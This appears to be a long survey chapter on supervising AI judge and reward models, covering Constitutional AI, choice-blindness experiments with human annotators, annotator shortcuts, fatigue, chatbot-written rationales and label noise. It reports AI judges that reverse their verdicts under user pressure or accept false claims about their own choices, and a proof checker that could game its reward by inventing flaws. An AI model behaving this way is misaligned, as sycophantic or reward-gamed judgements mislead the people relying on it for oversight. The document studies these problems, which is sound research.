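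On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger of their two judges scored 60.0, up from 48.6 before training. A copy of the same starting model trained to imitate 800,000 of R1's outputs scored 46.0, although it learned from them to answer questions, not to judge answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 65.7 to 72.9 per cent on pairs where one answer is checkably right, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 per cent on pairs that test which answer people preferred. This difference would make sense if the judge learned to spot wrong answers and answers to the wrong question, which is what it could learn from the manufactured pairs.

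### Feedback from written principles

Where developers can't check outcomes, they can write down what they want and have a model apply it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, one of which is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A language model reads a conversation, two possible replies and one principle drawn at random, and its probabilities for the two replies, such as 70 and 30 per cent, become the label. The researchers made 182,831 of these comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

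Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was tilted toward the new method, because crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer replies that engaged with a request over equally harmless evasions, while the older labels had rewarded evasion. Still, the change in instructions illustrates an advantage of using principles. A developer can correct the standard by rewriting a sentence, whereas a dataset of verdicts would have to be collected again. Training for too long caused familiar problems. The assistant became harsh or told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", whatever they had asked.

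But the feedback model can get only a little of its standard of judgement from the principles, which Bai and colleagues admit to having chosen in an ad hoc way. The principles are sixteen sentences that don't explain what a wise person would say about a given request. The model has to get that from a few hand-written examples and from its pretraining on human writing that nobody selected for good judgement.

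Reward models trained on the same preferences can still differ depending on the model they started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical human preferences, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma version ranked words about relationships, such as "love", relatively higher, while the Llama version favored words about individual achievement and freedom. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In their experiments, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Scoring one-word answers is very different from judging an argument,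 but if tens of thousands of explicit human verdicts leave so much of the starting model's bias in place, a short list of principles probably leaves more.

Developers still use the method. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which Claude uses to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The old constitution listed separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic thinks a model needs the reasons to judge unfamiliar situations well. The training material therefore includes human reasoning again, but as one company's general account of its aims, written with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, rather than as a record of people judging particular cases.

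### The middle course

Many developers combine the two approaches. One way is to train a model to imitate examples first, then use reinforcement learning. The developers of the original AlphaGo did this, and valued human moves for the fast, direct feedback they gave early in training. R1 was likewise trained on rewritten examples before reinforcement learning, and researchers have trained debaters on human transcripts before training them through self-play.

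Imitation comes first because reinforcement learning needs some successes. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about which reasoning was better. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. If imitation raises its success rate to 20 per cent, that chance becomes 97 per cent.

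This argument is weaker for judges. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so it has plenty of successes, but too many are luck. The rule in J1 helps because independent guesses get both orders right only a quarter of the time. However, it doesn't stop a judge from preferring the £54 coat answer because it is short.

That is why some researchers keep human judgement as a yardstick for reasons that the model finds itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues do this by rewarding matches with annotators' reasons. Shao and colleagues came to a similar position after training a checker of proofs. Mathematicians had given each proof a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker earned more the closer its own score $s'$ came:

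$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A checker could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore graded a sample of the checker's written analyses, and a second model learned to grade the same way. The researchers then multiplied the checker's reward by the second model's grade. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds of training, people no longer needed to label proofs. Instead, the checker analysed each proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the automatic reviews confirmed it.

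Bai and colleagues belong here too, although they removed human labels for harm. They say their long-term aim is to make human supervision as effective as possible, and they suggest, for later work, training models to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate AI.

### Where the views part

The views differ over how truthful records have to be. Suppose the coat annotator liked the short answer at a glance and worked out the discount only when asked for a reason. The record then gives a false account of how the annotator judged, which matters to someone who wants a model to learn how people judge. It's still fine for someone who wants a yardstick, because the discount is a good reason to prefer Answer A. Supporters of pure outcome supervision don't need the reason, only a correct verdict.

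They also disagree about whether a model will learn the faults in the records it is trained on. Random mistakes might average out over thousands of items, but a habit that most annotators share, such as rewarding tidy layout, won't. Switching to outcomes removes this problem only if the outcomes don't come from the same annotators.

Both sides tend to be too sure about whether reasons add anything to verdicts. Shao and colleagues got much better reasons from their checker, but its scores became no more accurate. Bai and colleagues had models criticise their own replies before revising them, but the larger models' revisions were about as harmless without the criticism. Better reasons could still be worth the effort if a person has to act on them, or if they help on unfamiliar material, which neither study tested.

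The hardest disagreement is over whether a learner can surpass its teachers. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player, but it received the result of each game it played. Christiano and Ought hope to surpass individual annotators by combining many small human judgements, and supporters of the middle course hope that a model can start from human reasons and improve on them. To test whether an oversight model has done either, an experimenter needs questions that the annotators get wrong and an independent way to know the correct answers.

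## Whether written reasons show what drove the judgement

A developer who uses rationales written after a verdict to teach a model how people judge assumes that people can report what drove their judgement. Psychologists have debated this assumption since the 1970s, and in 2026 a researcher tried one of their methods on people comparing AI answers.

### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who are asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgement, much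 as an outsider would, rather than remembering how they judged.

Another of their experiments tests this idea more directly. Women read a long file about a job applicant, in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from a bare description of each detail. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how much they liked her, the readers' reports had a correlation of −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Because the readers were accurate only where the outsiders were too, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a strict standard, under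 which a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The researchers acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that in several of the experiments the reason people gave may have been a real cause alongside the hidden one. They also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Debate over the stocking study continues, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on it have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

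Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the problem was the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result of 315, but can't describe how they retrieved the sum of 3 and 4. Reports are trustworthy when people speak while they work, or straight afterwards about that particular case, and say what went through their minds without having to explain or generalise. The question also shouldn't supply the answer, because a person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything, whereas someone who mentions X unprompted probably did use it.

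When experimenters met these conditions, what people said matched what they did. In one card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Explanations differ because they require people to go beyond what they were attending to, and having to explain can change how people think.

By this standard, the think-aloud recordings of Wurgaft and colleagues are good evidence of how people reasoned, and the justifications in HelpSteer3 are poor evidence. But even an accurate recording can omit what decided the judgement, because steps that have become automatic leave no trace in short-term memory. A shopper who had talked aloud while examining the stockings would probably not have mentioned position either. Ericsson and Simon quote an older psychologist's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it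 positively contains".

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than you would expect from their papers' titles. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people asked to explain themselves often make up a theory about their own behaviour. A rationale written after a verdict is an explanation of this kind, so neither pair would put much trust in it as a report of what caused the verdict.

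In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. On this view, an annotator's rationale defends a verdict the annotator already holds. Mercier and Sperber also think that people scrutinise their own arguments much less than other people's. If they are right, someone other than the annotator should check the rationale.

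### Swapped photographs

The stockings experiment shows that the shoppers were mistaken as a group, but it can't show that any particular shopper was, since some would have chosen the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistakes by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

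Researchers asked people to explain why they had chosen a photograph of a face, after swapping it for one they had not chosen. People noticed at once in only 13 per cent of 354 swaps, and in no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced later. When they didn't notice, they generally explained a choice they had not made, which the researchers called choice blindness. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the wrong photograph had, so it can't have been the reason for the choice. A few fitted only the face the person had actually chosen, as when someone looking at a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

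*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), by the same group, presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people tasting jam and smelling tea detected no more than a third of swaps, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

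### Swapped answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the trick of secretly swapping people's choices to preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. People raised no objection to 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent), and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Justifications written after an unnoticed swap matched those for real choices in length and writing time.

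In one pair, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The annotator chose a hedged but relevant answer, according to which people associated the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil, and the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page displayed the other answer in its place, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The annotator wrote that it gave "specific and accurate information" by stating how bright the object is, and that this cleared up misconceptions. The chosen answer doesn't mention that ranking, so the ranking cannot have been the reason for the choice. It is also a weak reason for preferring the swapped answer, which never explains the name and wrongly implies that the sun appears in the night sky.

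Wu sorted what people wrote by which response it matched:

| What the annotator wrote after a swap | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that fits the response on the page | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| A reason that fits the response they had really chosen | 69 | It had more detail on what Columbus wanted to do |
| Praise too vague to match to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

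The 91 per cent figure makes confabulation look more common than these counts do. Only the 42 reasons that fit the displayed response, about a fifth of all swaps, are clear cases of people explaining a choice with something that played no part in it. More people wrote a reason that applied to their original choice. Someone who praised the detail about Columbus was looking at a response that lacked it, which suggests that they remembered their first reading and perhaps barely glanced at the new page. The detail may not have decided their choice, since they could have thought of it just afterwards, but the reason did come from the comparison they had made. The 71 vague justifications show little about self-knowledge, and a model could learn almost nothing from them even without a swap.

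Some features of the design probably raised the 91 per cent. The page had no button for reporting a mistake, and people had to write something to continue. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the annotator explicitly said the displayed response was not the one they had picked, so anyone who merely criticised it counted as fooled. The page showed only one response, while many professional tools keep both in view. Language models first sorted the justifications, and although Wu reports manual checks, telling a remembered reason from an adopted one takes some judgement. The stated margin of error (86 to 94 per cent) assumes the 200 swaps were independent, but they came from 50 people, most of whom behaved the same way all four times, so the true uncertainty is larger. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with preference annotators.

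### Noticing without saying so

People who don't object when their choice is swapped may still have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. They showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking the person to explain the choice, and measured the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they told people about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

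People objected on the spot to 295 of 512 swaps. Of the 206 swaps that Grassi and colleagues treat as unreported, people later picked out 135, or 65.5 per cent. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they objected. Many who had kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the odd pictures were part of the experiment. Of the ten people in the colour photograph group who never objected, eight said they had gone along with the swap and given reasons for the picture in front of them.

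That overall figure combines very different results for two kinds of picture. People later identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps with colour photographs, but only 20 of 68 with black-and-white faces, the kind of picture used in most earlier studies. With the faces, they also wrongly picked out a fair number of pairs that nobody had swapped. Choice blindness may therefore depend partly on how forgettable the options are. Some pairs of AI responses to the same question could be as hard to keep apart in memory as the faces, and others as easy as the colour photographs.

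People may accept a swapped choice even when they can easily object. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button reading "I actually prefer the other face". They pressed it in 1.6 per cent of ordinary trials, but after a plain swap they accepted the wrong face 77 per cent of the time. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable. Whether people report a swap therefore depends partly on trust, and an annotator has little reason to suspect that a website has mixed up two answers.

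In Wu's own data, 40 per cent of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps after the task, including nine who could describe the trick but had never objected. Wu argues that this hardly matters in practice, because annotation platforms store what people enter, not what they notice. That is a fair point about training data, since a rationale written to be obliging is as misleading as one written in good faith. But the annotators' awareness does matter for what the experiment shows about people. Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the judgement, so someone who notices a swap and plays along isn't confabulating.

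### From swaps to ordinary rationales

Even if every annotator who didn't mention a swap had truly missed it, it wouldn't follow that annotators invent their reasons when nothing is swapped. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility, noting that if explanations of real and swapped choices look alike, truthful reporting might be the thing that needs proof. But a true explanation can look just like an invented one. The resemblance does show that nobody can pick out the true reports by reading them, so a developer can't clean a dataset by discarding rationales that sound hesitant or thin.

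Finding out whether a rationale is true requires an experiment. If an annotator writes that Answer B lost because its total was wrong, a researcher can correct only the total and show the pair to a similar group of annotators. If they prefer Answer A as often as the original group did, the total probably wasn't the reason for the preference. Researchers can also apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing outsiders the two answers and the verdict and asking them to guess the reason. If these guesses predict the effect of such corrections as well as the annotators' rationales do, the annotators have added no private knowledge, and a developer might get equally good explanations from someone who never made the judgement. Tracking what annotators read before they decide can at least identify reasons based on passages they never looked at.

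Using AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. Wu tested fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025, using prompts without further training. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected in 99 of 100 trials. But in a case that Wu prints, it first called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same response as focused and clear after being told it had chosen it.

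The models had an advantage over the human annotators because they could reread their first reply in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a letter, without reasons, acceptance of false statements about their choice rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, so the "over 50%" in Wu's abstract doesn't describe a typical model. The models gave way to open pressure far more often than they accepted false statements. Wu told them correctly what they had chosen, but added that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. In the thirteen models with clean data, the median rate of giving way was 91.4 per cent. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since many of the pairs are close. Wu's human annotators matched the dataset's own labels only 56.1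 per cent of the time. But a judge that changes its verdict because someone asks it to is no use as an overseer.

### True reports and good reasons

All this evidence concerns whether a rationale accurately describes what caused a verdict. Whether it is a good reason for the verdict is a separate question, and the two can have different answers. The coat annotator, for example, picked Answer A because it was short and did the sum only when asked to explain. The rationale misstates what caused the verdict, but the sum is an excellent reason for it. Anyone can check the sum without knowing anything about the annotator, and a model that learned to work through discounts this way would judge other discounts correctly.

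If someone played Wu's trick on the same annotator, the page would show the long, tidy Answer B, with its total of £52, as the one they chose. They could easily write that it has a clear layout and explains every line, which is true, but they could not defend its total with correct arithmetic, because doing the sum would reveal the mistake. Reasons that can be checked are harder to attach to the wrong answer than general praise, but they protect the record only if someone checks them. The annotator in the "morning star" case called an answer accurate, apparently without checking.

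Ericsson and Simon warned that asking people to explain a judgement makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored. That spoils the data for a psychologist studying natural judgement, but a developer of oversight models who wants sound verdicts may welcome it, provided annotators can still change their verdict after writing the reason. Wu suggests going further and having annotators state their criteria before they choose.

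A developer could also ignore what caused the verdicts and have a second person check each rationale, keeping only the sound ones. That would improve the reasons but could leave the verdicts badly skewed. For example, an annotator might judge 100 pairs of answers about discounts, always preferring the short answer and finding a reason afterwards. If the short answer is right half the time, checking would remove the 50 pairs in which it was wrong. The remaining 50 would have correct verdicts and correct arithmetic, but the short answer would win every time, so a model trained on them could match every verdict by counting words. The arithmetic in the rationales would be worth learning, but to stop the model from also learning the annotator's habit, the developer would need to know what had driven the choices or add pairs in which the long answer is right.

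Discounts are also a favourable case, because a checker can use arithmetic to find out who is right. If an annotator writes that a reply to a grieving user was better because it was warmer, a checker can confirm that the reply is warm, but not that its warmth made it better. Much of the evidence for that claim would have to come from people really preferring such replies for their warmth, so it matters a great deal whether the annotator gave their real reason.

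## How shortcuts, fatigue and machine-written text enter the records

Some annotators can't report a real reason because they haven't made a real judgement. They may stop reading halfway through an answer, tire after hundreds of items, rate something they have no view about, or paste in a chatbot's reply. The record looks much the same in each case.

### Stopping before the end

An annotator shortcut is an easy cue or habit that takes the place of the judgement a developer wants. Pay can encourage shortcuts, since someone who gets a fixed $3 for ten comparisons earns more per hour by reading less. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) hired 300 people at that rate to compare 1,000 pairs of AI answers, with three people judging each pair. They told people to read both answers carefully, and tracked how much they read by blurring the text except under the mouse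 pointer. People usually read the beginnings but skipped more words as an answer went on. They also skipped more words in the answer they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16).

This suggests that many people decide partway through reading. That's often reasonable, since a bad start can be enough reason to reject an answer. But in the coat example, Answer B's wrong total comes at the end, after the tidy layout has already impressed the reader.

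Agreement among the three annotators was only 0.25, where 0 is chance. Skimming doesn't explain this, because annotators who agreed with each other had covered 58 per cent of the words and those who disagreed had covered 57 per cent. Nobody gets close to 100 per cent, because the pointer passes over small words too quickly for them to be counted. Those who disagreed also read more slowly and went back and forth between the answers more often, presumably because they found those pairs hard.

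Skimming can cause errors even when annotators agree. If all three skip the last line of Answer B, they may all make the same wrong judgment. Comparing their judgments can expose a shortcut only if some annotators take it and others don't.

Tracking also gives only limited evidence of what people were thinking. One user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties, and an annotator rejected an answer suggesting a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix in favour of one that digressed into using mayonnaise as a weapon. The pointer stayed on the weapon passage for some time, but that doesn't show whether the annotator chose the answer for its oddity. Blurred text is also slow to read, which may encourage skipping. And people picked their reasons from a list of five, such as "More Accurate", so the study doesn't show how skimming affects written rationales. Unlike the shoppers choosing stockings,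 these annotators didn't favour an answer because of its position.

### Wording that gives the answer away

De Langis and colleagues didn't train a model, but there is older evidence that models learn annotators' shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the second sentences to fit a required answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. Without the first, it should have done little better than guess among the three answers, but it got about 67 per cent right on one large dataset and 53 per cent on another. Workers who had to write a contradiction often just added a negative word such as "nobody", so a model could learn to link that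 word with contradiction and ignore the first sentence.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva and colleagues tested whether models learn the habits of individual annotators. Models scored higher when they were given an identifier for the annotator who wrote each example, and they often did worse on examples from annotators who were not in the training data. A fair test of an oversight model should therefore use new annotators as well as new items.

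Developers could adapt the first experiment to preference data by hiding the user's question and measuring how often a model still predicts the verdict. Some success would be legitimate, because a rude or garbled answer is bad whatever the question was. But a model that did almost as well without the question as with it would probably have learned to judge style.

### Seven batches of tweets

Annotators may take more shortcuts as they tire. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, have unusually good data on this because their software logged the time of every label. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled about 3,500 tweets in seven batches of 500 as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement among them fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and dropped most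 sharply between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64. Agreement over the whole dataset was 0.76, which is conventionally rated "excellent", so the overall figure doesn't show the decline.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but one finding that seems to support it could have another cause. The students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people might when they stop paying attention, and the trend was clear for two of the three. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in a training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But shuffling the labels of the final dataset at random would give an average run of about 1.6, because 85 per cent of them are negative or neutral. A batch with few positive tweets would have longer runs even if nobody was tired.

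The students' speed doesn't fit the fatigue explanation well. They got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Agreement depended much more on how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet:

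| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and judge borderline cases similarly, but that their standards can diverge when the work is spread over several days. They also blame the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh lasted for a month before the end of the semester. The students probably fitted the work in when they could.

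Another possible explanation is that the students conferred. All three reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, which is unlikely unless they had arranged to work together. The software hid each student's labels from the other two, but it couldn't stop them from talking. Agreement of 0.98 is also very high for a task in which the researchers themselves consider the line between negative and neutral ambiguous, and slow drift doesn't easily explain why agreement drops to 0.80 within the hour. There is no direct evidence that the students conferred, but if they did, the later batches may show how much they would have agreed independently from the start. An experimenter could separate these explanations by repeating tweets from the first batch in the last one and keeping the annotators apart throughout.

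The students recorded only labels. Their software had a comment field, but nobody used it, so the study can't show how fatigue affects written rationales. Tired annotators might write less or reuse stock phrases, which a developer could check by comparing each person's early and late rationales. The study also doesn't show whether fatigue affects what a model learns, because the researchers trained their sentiment classifiers on all the batches together.

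### The same question, a different answer

Annotators can contradict themselves without being tired or lazy. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that many people will answer a political question they have no opinion on, and answer it differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators do the same. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human verdicts train the reward model.) In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

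Those are extreme cases. Across PRISM, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 per cent of pairs. The equivalent figure for PluriHarms is 35.7 per cent, but that includes pairs in which one request was more harmful, so some of the ratings should have differed. When two PluriHarms requests meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29 per cent of the time, and by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time.

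The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But someone who rates everything at 100 can't be inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent annotators may favour strict ones. Nobody knows which of the changed verdicts were right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would give a better reward model.

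They doubt that carelessness is the whole explanation, because inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen out unstable annotators with a questionnaire. Written reasons might hide the inconsistency. The annotator who rated the greeting at both 10 and 100 could presumably have justified either score, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that both justifications would have sounded sincere.

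### Reasons from a chatbot

An annotator who has to give a reason can have a chatbot write it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarising task and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of them used a language model to do it.

Later estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting revealed it, which was 8 per cent of people on Prolific (four of 50) and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect organised fraud as well as ordinary workers using chatbots, since 41 per cent of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

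The newest measurement is far larger and gives a much lower rate. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least once a week, to 712,930 submissions they had made up to February 2026. They had used it for 1.0 per cent of the submissions, and the rate had not risen in more than three years. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it for a study at least once, 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the cases.

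The true share is probably higher than 1 per cent for written rationales. The figure covers every kind of study, including those that ask only for clicks, and it leaves out other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers also used. Workers also used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid tasks, and writing out reasons takes time. But the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, and including them would lower the rate.

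A developer with a small team should worry more about the few heavy chatbot users than about average use. A random group of 20 people from a pool like this one has a nearly two-in-three chance of including at least one of the heaviest 5 per cent of users. If that person also produces many of the records, a chatbot could have written a noticeable part of the dataset.

When Xu and Malkin doubled the length of their survey, they flagged one Prolific participant in 50 for chatbot use, compared with four in 50 for the shorter version. This doesn't support the idea that people turn to chatbots as they tire, but a ten-minute survey is a weak test of fatigue.

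Machine-written text isn't necessarily worse. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers. A dataset could therefore become more accurate if its annotators cheated by using ChatGPT. But it would no longer record human deliberation, and a developer who meant to reward a model for matching human reasons would instead reward it for matching ChatGPT's.

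The written reasons may also have little to do with the verdicts they accompany. The people Xu and Malkin flagged wrote a median of 31 words on one question, against 12 for everyone else, and their answers covered more themes and were more alike. But 67 per cent of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91 per cent of the others. All three chatbots the researchers tested passed it, so the flagged people had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. A preference record made this way would pair a careless verdict with a fluent reason, and plain imitation training would put nearly all its weight on the reason.

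### What wrong verdicts do to a reward model

None of those studies trained an oversight model on the affected records. Wu, however, tested the effect of wrong verdicts by reversing a random share of the verdicts in 160,800 human comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data. Reversing 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the verdicts lowered accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points, but the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The gap halved when 16.3 per cent of verdicts were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger one.

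The Bradley-Terry formula shows how errors in annotators' verdicts can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher. If 95 of 100 annotators prefer Answer A, the formula gives a score gap of about 2.9. Reversing a random fifth of the verdicts leaves only 77 in favour of A and shrinks the gap to 1.2. Answer A still scores higher, so a test that only checks which answer came first doesn't detect the change.

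Wu found that, with 30 per cent of verdicts reversed, the smaller reward model disagreed with its clean counterpart on about a fifth of the test pairs. The reversals therefore did more than shrink every gap in proportion, which would have left the model's choices unchanged and done little damage. The model also relied more on answer length, a surface cue, with the correlation between length and score rising from 0.16 to 0.29.

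Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the clean model to grade the picks. The more verdicts Wu had reversed in a model's training data, the less its picks improved as the number of answers grew. Yet each corrupted model gave its own picks higher and higher scores, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving. The trend is concerning, although the clean model isn't a neutral grader because it was trained on the same imperfect dataset.

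It also matters which verdicts are wrong. When Wu reversed the verdicts on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest winners, most of the signal remained, but reversing the closest 30 per cent nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls. Ordinary mistakes should do less damage, though, because a person who can't tell two answers apart would still get about half of the close pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. A shortcut that most annotators share could be harder to notice than either kind of error, since it would also affect the test verdicts and accuracy might not fall at all.

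### Cleaning up human comments

Researchers can study contamination in written text through code review, in which programmers comment on each other's proposed changes before accepting them. Developers use these comments to train models that criticise code. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) inspected 383 comments from a widely used dataset and judged 184 (48 per cent) unfit for a model to imitate.

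Few of these comments were careless. In 98 of them the reviewer asked a question or made a remark without requesting a change, 25 were vague or unsure, and 61 depended on something outside the code the model sees. Training on comments that depend on unseen code teaches a model to guess at criticisms it couldn't have worked out. An honest human record can therefore be bad training data if the person knew more than the model does.

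Centellas-Claros and colleagues asked two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to find the usable comments. The best attempt on their sample scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect and random sorting scored 0.55. A current model might do much better. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had earlier tried cleaning comments from the same dataset, but Centellas-Claros and colleagues report that this only partly improved the comments that models later wrote.

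A developer can also rewrite bad comments instead of throwing them away. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) used a language model to make human comments clearer, more concise and more polite. They trained the same model on three versions of 20,000 comments, holding back a quarter of each version for testing. Its score for overlap with the wording of the test comments was 7.71 with the original comments, 11.26 with all of them rewritten, and 11.05 with only the poor ones rewritten.

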